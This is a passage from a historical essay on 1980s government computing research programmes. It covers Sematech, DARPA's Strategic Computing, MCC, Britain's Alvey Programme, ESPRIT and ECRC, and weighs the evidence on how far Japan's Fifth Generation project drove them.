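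American policymakers copied the consortium model in Sematech, which 14 chipmakers formed in 1987. The Defense Department paid about half of Sematech's annual budget of roughly $200 million. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examines whether Sematech made its members spend more or less on research.

They tested two explanations for why firms joined. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, firms agree to pay for research that would also benefit their competitors and that none of them would fund alone, so total spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, firms stop paying separately for the same work, so total spending should fall.

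The savings from sharing could be large. Suppose that 14 firms of equal size each contribute 1 percent of their sales and the government matches the total. The consortium's budget is then 28 percent of one firm's sales. If a member finds a dollar of this research as useful as 10 cents of its own, it can cut its own research by 2.8 percent of sales without losing anything. After its 1 percent contribution, it saves 1.8 percent of sales, compared with the roughly 10 percent that Sematech's members had been spending on research.

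Irwin and Klenow used accounts from 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of Sematech's 14 members. They compared members with non-members, allowing for each firm's usual level of research, its age and the year. They estimated that Sematech led members to cut their total research spending, including their payments to the consortium, by about $300 million a year. They took this as evidence that members were sharing research rather than duplicating it, and argued that such sharing gives no grounds for a subsidy because firms already profit from avoiding duplication. Their results for profits, investment and productivity were much less informative.

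Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, thought this conclusion went too far. The measured effect was small and marginally significant. Shared research can also raise spending if it makes further projects worthwhile. For example, two companies might need the same three preliminary studies before each can develop its own product. If the studies cost too much for either company alone, neither product goes ahead, but splitting the cost might make both worth developing.

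They also pointed out that if members got the same knowledge for less money, the fall in spending was a benefit. Members kept funding Sematech after the federal subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before, which suggests they found it useful. Consortia make it harder to judge from budgets whether a race is speeding up, because members can keep research moving at the same pace while spending less.

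### Which industries the state supported

Consortia were a small part of Japanese industrial policy. Many people in the 1980s believed that the government had picked the industries that would grow and directed money to them. Beason and Weinstein tested this belief in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (1993; final version 1996). They looked at cheap government loans, subsidies, tax relief and protection from imports. Since almost every industry received some support, they measured how much more or less each one got than the average.

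Beason's study found that a disproportionate share of government help went to slow-growing industries, and found no evidence that it raised productivity. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, a free-market advocacy site, Beason ranks electrical machinery, which included most of the technology sector, near the bottom for support. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Chinese Industrial Policy is Failing* (2022) calls the work an important turning point because sceptics had little hard data before it.

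In *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (2008), Pinkovskiy, then an undergraduate at Columbia, repeated the analysis for the 1990s without the trade measures. Electrical machinery grew fastest but got a slightly smaller share of its loans from the Japan Development Bank than the average industry. The bank's share of loans to electricity, gas and water companies was 81 percentage points above average. Pinkovskiy found no robust link between support and growth. Tax relief appeared to help when he left out mining, but he thought this probably came from tax data that lumped different kinds of machinery together.

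These studies are good evidence that Japan's government did not consistently back the winners, but weaker evidence that its help was harmful. Politicians often support an industry because it is struggling, so slow growth may have caused the support. Figures for whole industries are also weak evidence about research consortia, which cost far less and often pursued narrow technical goals.

Research on China suggests that how a government gives support matters. Economists found that productivity at medium and large Chinese enterprises grew faster between 1998 and 2007 when subsidies, loans, tax holidays and tariffs went to competitive industries or were spread across many firms. This is compatible with the Japanese finding that rivalry harms consortia, because a Chinese firm could use a subsidy to beat its competitors, while a Japanese firm in a consortium had to help them. MITI's mainframe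 and supercomputer projects differed in the same way.

The Chinese data end long before the country's AI programmes of the 2020s, so they cannot show how those programmes are performing. The newest research on industrial policy mostly covers narrower questions, such as whether public research during the space race or factory-building during the Second World War changed what firms did. Better methods have made such cases easier to study, but they cannot settle whether industrial policy works in general. The newer research therefore does not overturn the Japanese estimates, but it weakens the case for applying Beason and Weinstein's result to every kind of state support.

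### Why basic research could succeed without a market

If consortia did best at basic research, the Fifth Generation project should have been a good candidate, yet almost nobody bought its technology.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from how the studies define success. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured patents in the targeted fields, but a firm can patent a processor that no customer wants. Japan's Humanoid Robotics Project (1998 to 2002), for example, began just as the measured benefit of robot consortia was increasing, and it met some of its technical goals. But Lechevalier and colleagues report that it produced no commercial results, and that critics blamed the lack of a clear route from research to product.

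Basic research suits a consortium because firms can share early findings fairly safely when none of them is about to sell anything based on those findings. For the same reason, the research may be slow to reach customers, since someone still has to do the expensive work of finding a use, designing a product and persuading people to buy it. The patent studies suggest that a consortium can help with the early stages, but they give no reason to expect that the companies will go on to turn the research into products and sell them.

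The project was also less devoted to basic research than its goals suggest, since ICOT had promised a large machine by a fixed date. The managers' ratings combined a project's ambition with its kind of research, so an ambitious engineering project could score fairly high. The statistics therefore give more support to the research on languages and parallel programming than to the decision to build custom hardware.

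Average results are also a poor basis for predicting how any one project will turn out, particularly a very large one when most of the projects studied were smaller and shorter. Consortia in the 2002 sample had an average budget of about 9.6 billion yen, while the Fifth Generation project cost about 54 billion. Half of the consortia lasted between four and eight years, and the longest lasted 13, the same as the Fifth Generation project with its follow-on.

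### Patents and leadership in a race

All of these estimates compare firms within one country. If the members of a Japanese consortium gain 5 percent on Japanese outsiders while American firms gain 20 percent on both, the consortium will look like a success in these estimates even though Japan has fallen behind. The Sematech study has the same limitation, because it compares American members with other American companies.

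Patents also record little about timing or importance. A race may depend on who first sells a usable machine or whose software others adopt, and hundreds of patents on a rival design will not make up for losing. Some useful knowledge is never patented, and Sakakibara notes that much of what researchers learn in a consortium cannot even be written down.

A country can therefore have many moderately successful consortia while growth in its research output slows. In one sample of 195 Japanese projects, 119 began in the 1980s. Yet *Is Japan's Innovative Capacity in Decline?* (Branstetter and Nakamura, 2003) studied manufacturers over the 1980s and 1990s and found that growth in Japanese research output had slowed. The consortia may have made the slowdown milder, but gains of a few percent among their members were too small to prevent it.

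## How the United States reacted

On 8 December 1983 President Ronald Reagan signed the law that funded Strategic Computing, the main American government response to the Fifth Generation project. ICOT's first workstation started running that month. The Americans were therefore reacting to a plan, and had committed themselves before anyone could compare a Japanese machine with their own.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays companies and universities to develop risky technology for the armed forces, ran Strategic Computing until 1993. It spent almost exactly $1 billion on the programme, on top of its existing computing budget. This response cost more than twice as much as the Fifth Generation project, even at the exchange rate that makes the Japanese project look most expensive.

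*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the American reaction. DARPA commissioned the history in the early 1990s but never gave the two historians all the records it had promised, and later withdrew its funding. They relied heavily on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept in attics and garages. The book does not whitewash the agency, but the people interviewed were recalling 1983 when they already knew how the Japanese project had ended.

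### What DARPA wanted before the announcement

Robert Kahn (not Gilles Kahn, who reviewed ICOT) had helped design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. He took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. DARPA's funding had shrunk in real terms in the early 1970s, and a later director had cut basic AI research because he wanted results the armed forces could use. By 1982 Kahn's office had $82 million a year, and he wanted much more. He thought chip design, computers with many processors, and AI were all about to advance quickly.

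Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981, at the start of Reagan's defence build-up, and asked his staff for new ideas. He received Kahn's suggestion that autumn, just as Japan was presenting its plan. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

The stated reason for DARPA's programme changed twice in thirteen months, while the amount requested changed little. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He justified the spending by saying that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI. In his draft of May 1983, he asked for $689 million for the first phase of a ten-year programme and named the Soviet Union instead of Japan as the outside threat. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's final plan, appeared that October. It begins with "critical problems in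 defense" and recent technical advances, and requests about $600 million for the first phase.

The drafts show some Japanese influence on the technology. In May 1983 Kahn proposed raising the speed of logic machines from 10,000 inferences per second to 100 million by 1990. That was the minimum speed in the Japanese plan, and 1990 was the year JIPDEC had set for its prototypes. The October plan grouped its computers under four broader headings and no longer listed logic machines separately.

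### The book and Congress

Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983, after visiting Japan. They argued that the Japanese were about to take over AI, as they had taken over other technologies invented in the United States, and that Americans could not see it coming. Feigenbaum told the House science committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He recommended DARPA, which had funded his research for years, as one of the bodies that could organise a response, and compared the agency to MITI.

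Many computer scientists thought he was raising a false alarm, but Congress took him much more seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. DARPA was asking for $50 million to start Strategic Computing in fiscal 1984, and Battista said it should spend substantially more.

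Roland and Shiman present this exchange as a sign that Feigenbaum's alarm had spread to Congress. It may have, but the book came out that same year, and Battista's own examples were cars and microchips. Japanese companies were already selling both in America, which was probably reason enough to worry about computers, even without the book.

The urging also did little for the first year's budget. DARPA spent $49.1 million in fiscal 1984, almost exactly what it had requested.

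### Selling the programme

Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan to look at the project, and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States in computing and AI and were taking the wrong approach. Cooper thought the project mainly reflected Japan's need for machine translation, but he still presented it as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had made a trip to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument.

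This confession is remarkable but slightly convenient, because by the time Roland and Shiman were doing their research, nobody would have wanted to say that the Fifth Generation had frightened him. Some of the alarm around Cooper was certainly real. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief and Cooper's superior, worried about the Japanese project, as did Michael Dertouzos, who ran a large computing laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote to the heads of computer companies to warn them. Japan was also one of Kahn's reasons for wanting a larger budget.

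DARPA had three arguments for the programme and changed their order to suit the audience. It opened with funding for equipment and basic technology when speaking to researchers, with the machines they would get when speaking to the armed forces, and with competition from Japan when speaking to Congress. The argument about Japan was not enough even for Congress, however. When Cooper first raised the idea there privately, members and their aides liked it but told him that a request for $600 million or $700 million needed a clear and forceful proposal. He concluded that he had to promise specific military products.

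Kahn hated the demand for such promises, which he compared to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. He wanted to build up the underlying technology and see what it made possible. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly recruited computer scientist, lead a rewrite of the plan around military applications. Kahn then agreed to supply the timetables, provided nobody's name appeared on the document.

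### Doubts at the time

Hardly anyone in American computing tried to stop DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. Many researchers thought the agency's claims were exaggerated, but the money was new, so nobody had to give up a grant to pay for it. One participant at a 1985 conference said the programme was already a success because "we've got the money".

The best-informed criticism came from two members of a Pentagon advisory panel. DeLauer had asked a Defense Science Board panel, led by the geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, to study military uses of the new computers. The panel endorsed DARPA's plans in December 1984, but Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett dissented. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360, the mainframe that MITI had once tried to outdo, and Everett had helped build one of the first air-defence computer networks. Both had managed projects of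 this size, and neither thought AI was as ready as DARPA claimed.

Everett wanted the armed forces to understand their problems better before they bought more computing power. Brooks thought the plan favoured glamorous projects over feasible ones and would waste the best young scientists on problems nobody could yet solve. He preferred to back powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Their objections were serious, but they appeared deep inside a favourable report a year after Congress had approved the money.

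Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new campaigning group, objected on other grounds. Its members feared that DARPA was building "killer robots", and many suspected the programme was a front for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to defend against nuclear missiles. Severo Ornstein, one of its leading members, also said AI had a history of false promises. The campaign did not hurt DARPA in the Pentagon, where officers quite liked the idea of such robots.

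### The pyramid

DARPA drew Strategic Computing as a pyramid. The bottom layer was shared infrastructure, including networks, research computers and a service that manufactured chips from researchers' designs. The next layer was microelectronics, followed by computer architecture, which mostly meant machines with many processors. The layer above that was AI software for vision, speech, ordinary language and expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules). Military applications were near the top, under the overall goal of machine intelligence.

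DARPA's program was planned in layers, each meant to support the one above. Faster chips would make better parallel computers, and those computers would be powerful enough for AI. The planners of the Fifth Generation had a similar plan, but DARPA did not tie everything to one programming language or one laboratory. In the first year it signed 39 research contracts, of which 16 were with companies, 15 with universities and eight with other laboratories. By 1987 it was supporting 153 projects at 91 institutions.

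DARPA's programme was still state-directed, because the agency set the goals and the timetable. According to *Computer technology*, a historical review in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA chose applications that would appeal to the armed services: a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, battle management software for the Navy and robot vehicles for the Army.

DARPA estimated that the robot vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could process 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and processed 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would need to run at least 10 billion instructions a second, while ordinary machines of the time ran 30 million or 40 million.

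### What came of the promises

Results varied widely across the programme. The targets below for speech and parallel computers come from Kahn's May 1983 draft, and the others come from the final plan.

| Part of the programme | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot land vehicle | cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report | passed obstacle tests in 1987, cancelled by 1988 |
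| Pilot's associate | help a pilot with navigation, tactics and aircraft systems in real time | strong demonstration in 1988, but no operational use by the end of the 1990s |
| Naval battle management | assess enemy forces, generate options and write plans | by 1987, did in 90 minutes a task that took fleet staff 15 hours |
| Speech | understand 10,000 words from any speaker in an office | 1,000 words at 94 percent accuracy by late 1989 |
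| Parallel computers | 1,000 processors by 1987 | a machine with about 65,000 simple processors in 1987 |

The Navy's software did well partly because the Pacific Fleet's staff used early versions and told the developers what to change. It also had the narrow job of tracking the readiness of ships and helping to assign them. A later planning tool helped the Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Each success depended on software written for one task. DARPA had hoped for general-purpose AI programs that developers could adapt to almost any task, but it did not get them.

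Faster computers did not solve the problem, as many researchers had expected. Programs that worked on small examples broke down on larger ones. *ARPA and SCI*, a later review of the history, calls the results mixed and concludes that many of the goals were premature. Brooks and Everett had said much the same in 1984.

Cooper's insistence on applications caused trouble too. DARPA started the robot vehicle and the pilot's associate at the same time as the research they were supposed to use, so their builders had to use existing technology. ICOT had the opposite problem, since its large applications had to wait for its machines. In 1988 DARPA ordered the Air Force to turn the pilot's associate from an experiment into a finished product for an existing aircraft, and the engineers fell back on conservative designs. Officials declared the 1992 result an unqualified success, but Captain Carl Lizza,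 an Air Force scientist on the project, called it a failure.

DARPA had the most success with parallel computers. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the programme, funded several competing designs, began with small prototypes, and bought early models of the good ones for researchers to try. The best known was the Connection Machine, from a new company, Thinking Machines. Its designers intended it for AI, but the 1987 version could also do fast arithmetic, and scientists and engineers used it for heavy calculation. Intel also built a successful series of parallel computers with DARPA's help.

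Programming these machines remained hard, as ICOT also found with its own. In May 1993 government auditors said that DARPA had overemphasized hardware while the software was still primitive. They also confirmed that the agency had made no major purchases from rivals of Intel and Thinking Machines. DARPA removed Squires that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

A lack of money did not hold back networking at DARPA. Barry Leiner, who managed its network research, could have applied for Strategic Computing funds but chose not to, because he had enough already and did not want the publicity. This complicates the question Bowen raises in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* of what would have happened if the programme had supported networking instead of AI, given that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money.

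### Ten years of budgets

DARPA never received the money it had planned for. The figures in this table are in millions of dollars for each fiscal year.

| Year | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | 49 |
| 1985 | 95 | 63 to 72 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 |

Roland and Shiman give three different figures for 1985. The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress set aside for a computing centre at Syracuse University. Over the first five years DARPA spent about $455 million, roughly three quarters of the $595 million planned. If the ten-year total of $1 billion covers the same spending, about $540 million remained for 1989 to 1993, or a little over $100 million a year. On that basis, spending held up well after the early years, at about two thirds of the level DARPA had hoped for.

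Japan had very little to do with the changes in the programme's funding. The shortfall in 1985 came largely from Cooper's decision to transfer work on missile defence, including a new chip material, to the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1986 the main cause was a deficit-reduction law that forced automatic cuts across the government. Senators friendly to DARPA had just defeated an attempt to take $42 million from the programme, but it lost most of that sum to the automatic cuts anyway.

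One of DARPA's new leaders favoured anti-tank weapons, and another favoured a plane that could fly to the edge of space. The plane cost $100 million in 1987, about as much as all of Strategic Computing. A government that believed it was in a close race for machine intelligence would probably have set different priorities.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. He considered Strategic Computing an optimistic idea that DARPA had sold to Congress during a panic about Japan. He thought AI needed new ideas that money could not buy, though he did not consider it impossible, and he compared the current approach to rowing to the moon. His office's spending on AI and robotics, from all its funds, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Its spending on expert systems, which Feigenbaum had expected the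 Japanese to dominate, fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990.

Strategic Computing had its largest budget in 1988, the first full year of Schwartz's cuts to AI, so its total budget does not show what happened to the original goal. DARPA stopped issuing annual reports on the programme after that year. Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, did not mention Strategic Computing by name in his budget testimony the following March. A plan for a second phase, from 1990 to 1995, was never made public.

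Squires's work on parallel machines survived and became part of a government-wide effort in high-performance computing, which focused on weather forecasting, drug design and other scientific problems instead of machine intelligence. The White House science office proposed this effort in 1987, at a cost of $1.74 billion over five years, citing Japanese and European competition. Americans were still worried about Japan, but now the worry was about supercomputers and memory chips.

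The concern about supercomputers had begun separately, with a supercomputer project that MITI launched alongside the Fifth Generation. In August 1983, 165 people from government, universities and industry met to discuss it at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Cooper told them that DARPA would concentrate on AI and that conventional supercomputers had little use outside the national laboratories. Within ten years, DARPA was pursuing the supercomputing that he had turned down.

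Pressure to match the Fifth Generation helped start Strategic Computing, but that pressure had faded by 1987 at the latest. The programme continued, with funding well beyond its first phase, but DARPA did not adjust its budgets or dates in response to what ICOT did. Roland and Shiman attribute nearly every major shift after 1985 to domestic politics and changing opinions of AI.

### What the companies did

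American companies began to organise before DARPA had a plan to show them. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, partly in response to Dertouzos's warnings. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that their companies funded. It worked on computer-aided design, computer architecture, software, and chip packaging.

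Joining cost $150,000 at first and later $1 million, and members then chose which research to support. Those that paid for a project had exclusive use of its patents for three years. Members therefore had less reason to hold back ideas than the firms in MITI's consortia, though members that sold similar products were still rivals.

MCC had 19 members when it opened in September 1983. By 1985 it had 21 and a research budget of nearly $70 million a year, about the same as Strategic Computing's that year. Roland and Shiman also say MCC's members invested $300 million over eight years, an average of less than $40 million a year. Unless the two figures measure different things, MCC's spending must have fallen well below its 1985 level.

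Many of the companies that founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) did not want government money because of the rules that came with it. They also worried about antitrust law, under which a company that lost a case could owe three times the damage it had caused. IBM and AT&T, which had both recently been through long antitrust cases, stayed out. Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which cut this liability by two thirds for joint research. More than 173 consortia had registered under the act by 1991.

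MCC began before the law was passed, but the law probably made later consortia easier to form. It may also have been the most lasting American response to Japan's research programmes. It cost the government very little and let companies decide what to work on.

Sematech, a consortium of chipmakers formed in 1987, aimed to slow the growth of Japan's share of the chip market, especially in memory. Japanese companies had nearly wiped out American production of the most common type of memory chip. Roland and Shiman describe Sematech as partly a response to the Fifth Generation, but American chipmakers were losing sales to existing products and would have had the same problem if ICOT had never existed. Two earlier efforts also suggest that American concern about chips did not depend on the Fifth Generation. The Pentagon began a programme to improve military chips in 1979, two years before Japan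 announced its plan, and 40 companies set up a fund for university research on semiconductors in 1982.

### Cause or selling point

Roland and Shiman say four things together produced Strategic Computing: Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, Reagan's defence build-up, the Japanese project, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They think it futile to ask what would have happened without one of the four.

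DARPA would very probably have started a larger programme in AI and parallel computing even without the Japanese project. By the time Japan announced it in October 1981, Kahn had been pressing for more money since 1979, his budget was already rising, and Cooper had arrived looking for something to back. None of this depended on the announcement.

The early contracts suggest that the US government was not changing course in response to Japan. Squires received 92 proposals for parallel computers and signed six contracts in 1984. Five went to projects that were already under way and well known to DARPA, and only Thinking Machines was new. If the government had been changing course, it would probably have started more new work.

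Japan probably made more difference to the size of the programme. Kahn used Japanese spending to justify his first request, and Congress was more worried about Japan than either the administration or most computer scientists were. Cooper was exaggerating, but if members of Congress voted for the money because they believed him, then Japan was a cause of the budget, even though it was only a selling point for DARPA. Without it, Kahn might well have had to settle for a smaller increase spread over more years. It is impossible to say how much smaller, because the same Congress was also approving large increases in almost every other kind of defence research.

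MCC is the better example of an American reaction that Japan caused. Its founders were spending their own companies' money and had no legislature to persuade, so they had little reason to pretend that Japan was their motive. But even for them, Japan's success in selling chips and electronics had made the warning about the Fifth Generation much easier to believe.

In January 1990 the agencies behind the high-performance computing plan agreed to stop talking about competitiveness and to say instead that the country needed faster computers and networks. They needed the support of President George Bush, whose advisers disliked anything that resembled government planning of industry. Bush signed the High Performance Computing Act in December 1991.

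## Government computing programmes in Europe, the Soviet Union and China

Observers from 15 countries attended the Tokyo conference of October 1981, according to *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, Keliher's 1987 thesis on the British response. Ray cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed. Britain's Alvey Programme, which historians usually treat as the clearest European reply to Japan, also grew out of a dispute over a research budget that began before the conference.

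### The mission to Tokyo

Kenneth Baker, Britain's minister for information technology, wanted British computer companies to form joint ventures with Japanese ones. He sent six people to the conference to look for openings: a senior official, a defence scientist, a researcher from the banks and three professors of computing. MITI was not interested in British companies but wanted several British academics to join its project. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, reportedly compared working with Japan in AI to "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner".

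For *The Bureaucratic Imperative*, Ringrose (1994) interviewed 80 people about British policy in this period. The official who led the mission told her the team came home "deeply shaken". Its members thought Japanese companies would not want British partners until Britain improved its own technology, and they recommended a large government programme.

In September 1981 Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council, which paid for university research, projected a 25 percent cut in its microelectronics funding over five years. Laurence Clarke, an executive at the electronics company GEC who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas, who worked at a council laboratory, decided to fight the cut by proposing a national programme modelled on ESPRIT, a European programme that was still being planned.

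The two groups joined forces after the conference. In January 1982 they met for four days at Abingdon, near Oxford, and drafted a five-year, £250 million plan. Keliher writes that the struggle over the research budget had by then become part of a British response to Japan. Japan's announcement probably did more to persuade officials and ministers than to give the researchers new ideas.

### From artificial intelligence to chips

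The Abingdon plan concentrated on "intelligent knowledge based systems", a British name for AI. It set aside £60 million for AI research and demonstrations, nearly a quarter of the total. Baker's department presented the plan to industrialists later that month, and they objected that nobody had consulted them. Baker then set up a committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom. It included officials and industrialists but only one academic.

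The committee's plan allotted £26 million of its £350 million to AI research, about 7 percent. AI probably also received some of the £58 million for demonstration projects. Chips and the tools for designing them received £115 million. Ringrose attributes this division to the big hardware companies, GEC, Plessey and ICL, which were backed by the Ministry of Defence and had more influence than the smaller software firms and the academics.

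Derek Roberts of GEC led the group that planned the chip research while also helping to plan ESPRIT. He told Ringrose that the quickest way to write the British paper was to take the European one and remove whatever concerned the German and French companies. So the chip research, the largest part of Britain's response to the Fifth Generation, had little to do with what ICOT was building.

The government accepted most of the plan on 28 April 1983. In the House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1983), the minister Lord Trefgarne said that individual companies could not be expected to answer the Japanese initiative alone. When another member asked how much Japan was spending, Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report. The government had taken more than seven months to reply to that report, and it drew its share of the money, about £200 million, from what the departments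 already expected to spend. Neither the delay nor the funding suggests that ministers felt they were in a close race.

Margaret Thatcher's ministers disliked subsidies to industry, so officials designed the programme to get round their objections. The government would pay only for "pre-competitive" research, which companies do before they start designing rival products. Companies had to work with a partner and pay half the cost of their own research. The committee had wanted the state to pay 90 percent of the cost of some projects, but ministers refused because they thought companies with so little at stake would lose interest in using the results.

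Ringrose argues that the officials mainly wanted larger budgets and more responsibility. She set out to test a theory that predicts this, so she may have been quick to see it, but several officials openly described the manoeuvring to her. They had kept the programme well away from the market because ministers would not have accepted anything closer.

### What Alvey achieved

Brian Oakley, formerly the research council's secretary, ran the programme from a small office in the industry department, with staff on loan from companies. The programme had no central laboratory like ICOT. About 200 projects linked companies with universities and government laboratories, and most lasted around three years.

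Ray points out that Alvey, unlike MITI's consortia, expected companies to share their knowledge. The government paid nothing until the partners had agreed who would own the results, and many projects started late because the negotiations dragged on. Once the partners had agreed, any major change of direction needed the consent of all of them and the government. If a company withdrew because its plans had changed, the others had to manage without it.

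The trade department and the research council commissioned the official assessment, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), from Guy, Ray and others. It found that the programme had met its technical targets, brought universities and companies closer together and created lasting networks of researchers. But it reported a "major disappointment" on the programme's main aim, which was to make British industry more competitive. British companies lost market share during the programme, and several large ones passed wholly or partly into foreign hands. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80 percent of ICL, Britain's main computer maker.

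These losses do not show that Alvey was useless. In 1981 British companies had only 4 percent of the world market for information technology, compared with 19 percent for Japanese companies and 47 percent for American ones. About £40 million a year of public money was unlikely to change that much, and the companies might have done even worse without it. Products are more direct evidence, and Oakley admitted in *Look Back in Alvey* that the programme had not yet led to many new commercial successes. He blamed high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing in new products. He had an obvious reason to blame the economy, but the evaluators also thought that British companies lacked investors who were willing to wait.

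Keliher is more critical of the programme. He argues that the government let the industry write its own policy, and that the large defence and telecommunications companies used this to pay for their short-term needs. One software executive complained to him of "the electronics mafia ripping off the public purse", though a government technologist rudely rejected this accusation.

### Why ministers refused a second Alvey

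The committee had hoped the programme would run for ten years, but the government funded only five. In 1986 another committee, led by the industrialist Sir Austin Bide, proposed a successor. Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that Bide's committee wanted $800 million for research and $700 million to help people use the results.

Lord Young, the trade and industry secretary, turned this down in January 1988. He offered £29 million over three years, and the research council would add £55 million. His department had put £110 million into Alvey over five years, so its annual contribution fell by more than half.

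Ringrose records several reasons for the decision. Lord Young thought companies should pay for their own research, and the government's chief scientific adviser thought pre-competitive research did little for the economy. Some of the companies in Alvey were also much weaker than in 1982. Probably the most important reason was that Britain had just agreed to help pay for the second phase of ESPRIT. Under Treasury rules, the British share of European research came out of the budget of the department responsible. ESPRIT would therefore cost Lord Young's department about £200 million, and he saw no point in paying for similar research twice.

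The national programme stalled after its first funding cycle for reasons that did not depend on how well ICOT was doing. The Japanese project it was set up in response to was still running, and that project's budget was still rising.

### ESPRIT and the order of events

ESPRIT was the European Community's programme of shared research in information technology. Treleaven and Sakakibara describe it as a response to the Fifth Generation project. Keliher says it was "in no way a response", because the planning had begun before Japan announced anything.

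The dates mostly support Keliher. In 1978 the European Commission, the Community's executive body, set up a group to study long-term technology, and by 1980 the group was recommending a research programme. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, then brought together 12 large companies, including Siemens, Philips, Bull and ICL, to plan it. Ringrose dates their first meeting to 1980, and Franke and Röhr, in *Small Business Computers made in Europe (1960s–1980s)*, date it to the summer of 1981. Both dates precede the Tokyo conference.

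But Japan may have helped the plan get funding. Franke and Röhr, drawing on German government archives, show that there was little enthusiasm for joint programmes in the 1970s. The member governments rejected a joint research programme in 1976 and later cut another to less than a quarter of its proposed size. In May 1979 two German ministries agreed that they should not encourage the Commission to propose any more. By the end of 1982, however, the governments had approved a pilot for ESPRIT.

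Franke and Röhr call the Japanese announcement an important turning point. They give at least as much weight to Davignon's decision to involve the companies from the start, because the companies then lobbied their own governments. Europe was also losing sales to existing American and Japanese products. Japan's announcement probably made the programme easier to approve but did not create it.

ESPRIT paid for much the same kind of research as Alvey, partly because competition law and trade agreements restricted subsidies for work close to the market. The Community normally paid half the cost, according to *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* on CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. Each project needed at least two companies from different member states. The 12 companies that had helped plan the pilot received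 about 70 percent of its money.

The governments renewed ESPRIT, which Ringrose describes as a ten-year programme costing 4.7 billion ECU, the Community's accounting currency. Britain delayed the second phase for about a year because Thatcher wanted to limit the Community's budget. The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work* reported that about 3,000 researchers had almost run out of money by the time ministers agreed on $2 billion over five years.

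ESPRIT's results were not obviously better than Alvey's. Ray writes that companies gained mainly basic know-how and that the programme had no formal way to link its projects to users' needs. In the early 1990s an independent board, led by a former director of Philips, recommended replacing ESPRIT and two related programmes with something new. According to CORDIS's *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE*, the Commission answered that it had largely taken this advice into account in its next plans. ESPRIT continued until 1998.

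The difference in funding probably came from politics. A single British minister could end Alvey with a policy paper, while a government that wanted to stop ESPRIT had to oppose the other governments, the Commission and some of Europe's largest companies, all of which had helped create it.

Davignon, one of ESPRIT's founders, later led a review that recommended merging it with two related programmes. *Long Term Research in ESPRIT*, from ERCIM, a network of European research institutes, reports that the review also advised the Commission to commit only part of the budget at the start so that it could adjust the rest later. Davignon had come to share the worry that reviewers had about ICOT, that a long plan fixes too much too early.

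### Two institutes like ICOT

Two smaller European ventures resembled the Japanese project more closely. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* describes ECRC in Munich and the Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS) near Stockholm as overseas counterparts of ICOT, and says that ICOT's scientific ideas influenced them more than any fear of Japan did.

Bull, ICL and Siemens opened ECRC in 1984 and paid for it themselves. The *ICL Technical Journal* called it somewhat larger than ICOT, but Ray, relying on a 1992 newspaper report, gives it about 50 researchers, half as many as ICOT. ECRC may have shrunk between the two reports, or they may have counted different staff.

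ECRC also built special hardware, a Prolog processor called the KCM that worked alongside an ordinary Unix machine. Tech Monitor reported the partners' claim that it ran Prolog 10 to 20 times as fast as workstations without it. Its designers' measurements suggest that the features specific to Prolog supplied only a small part of this speedup. But ECRC had not built its whole programme around the machine. Ray notes that ECRC chose modest projects tied to its owners' needs and changed its emphasis as circumstances changed.

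Its best-known result was CHIP, a logic programming system that solves problems with huge numbers of possible combinations, such as scheduling a factory. CORDIS reports that all three owners incorporated CHIP into their product lines. ICOT's reviewers had found nothing comparable at the Japanese computer makers.

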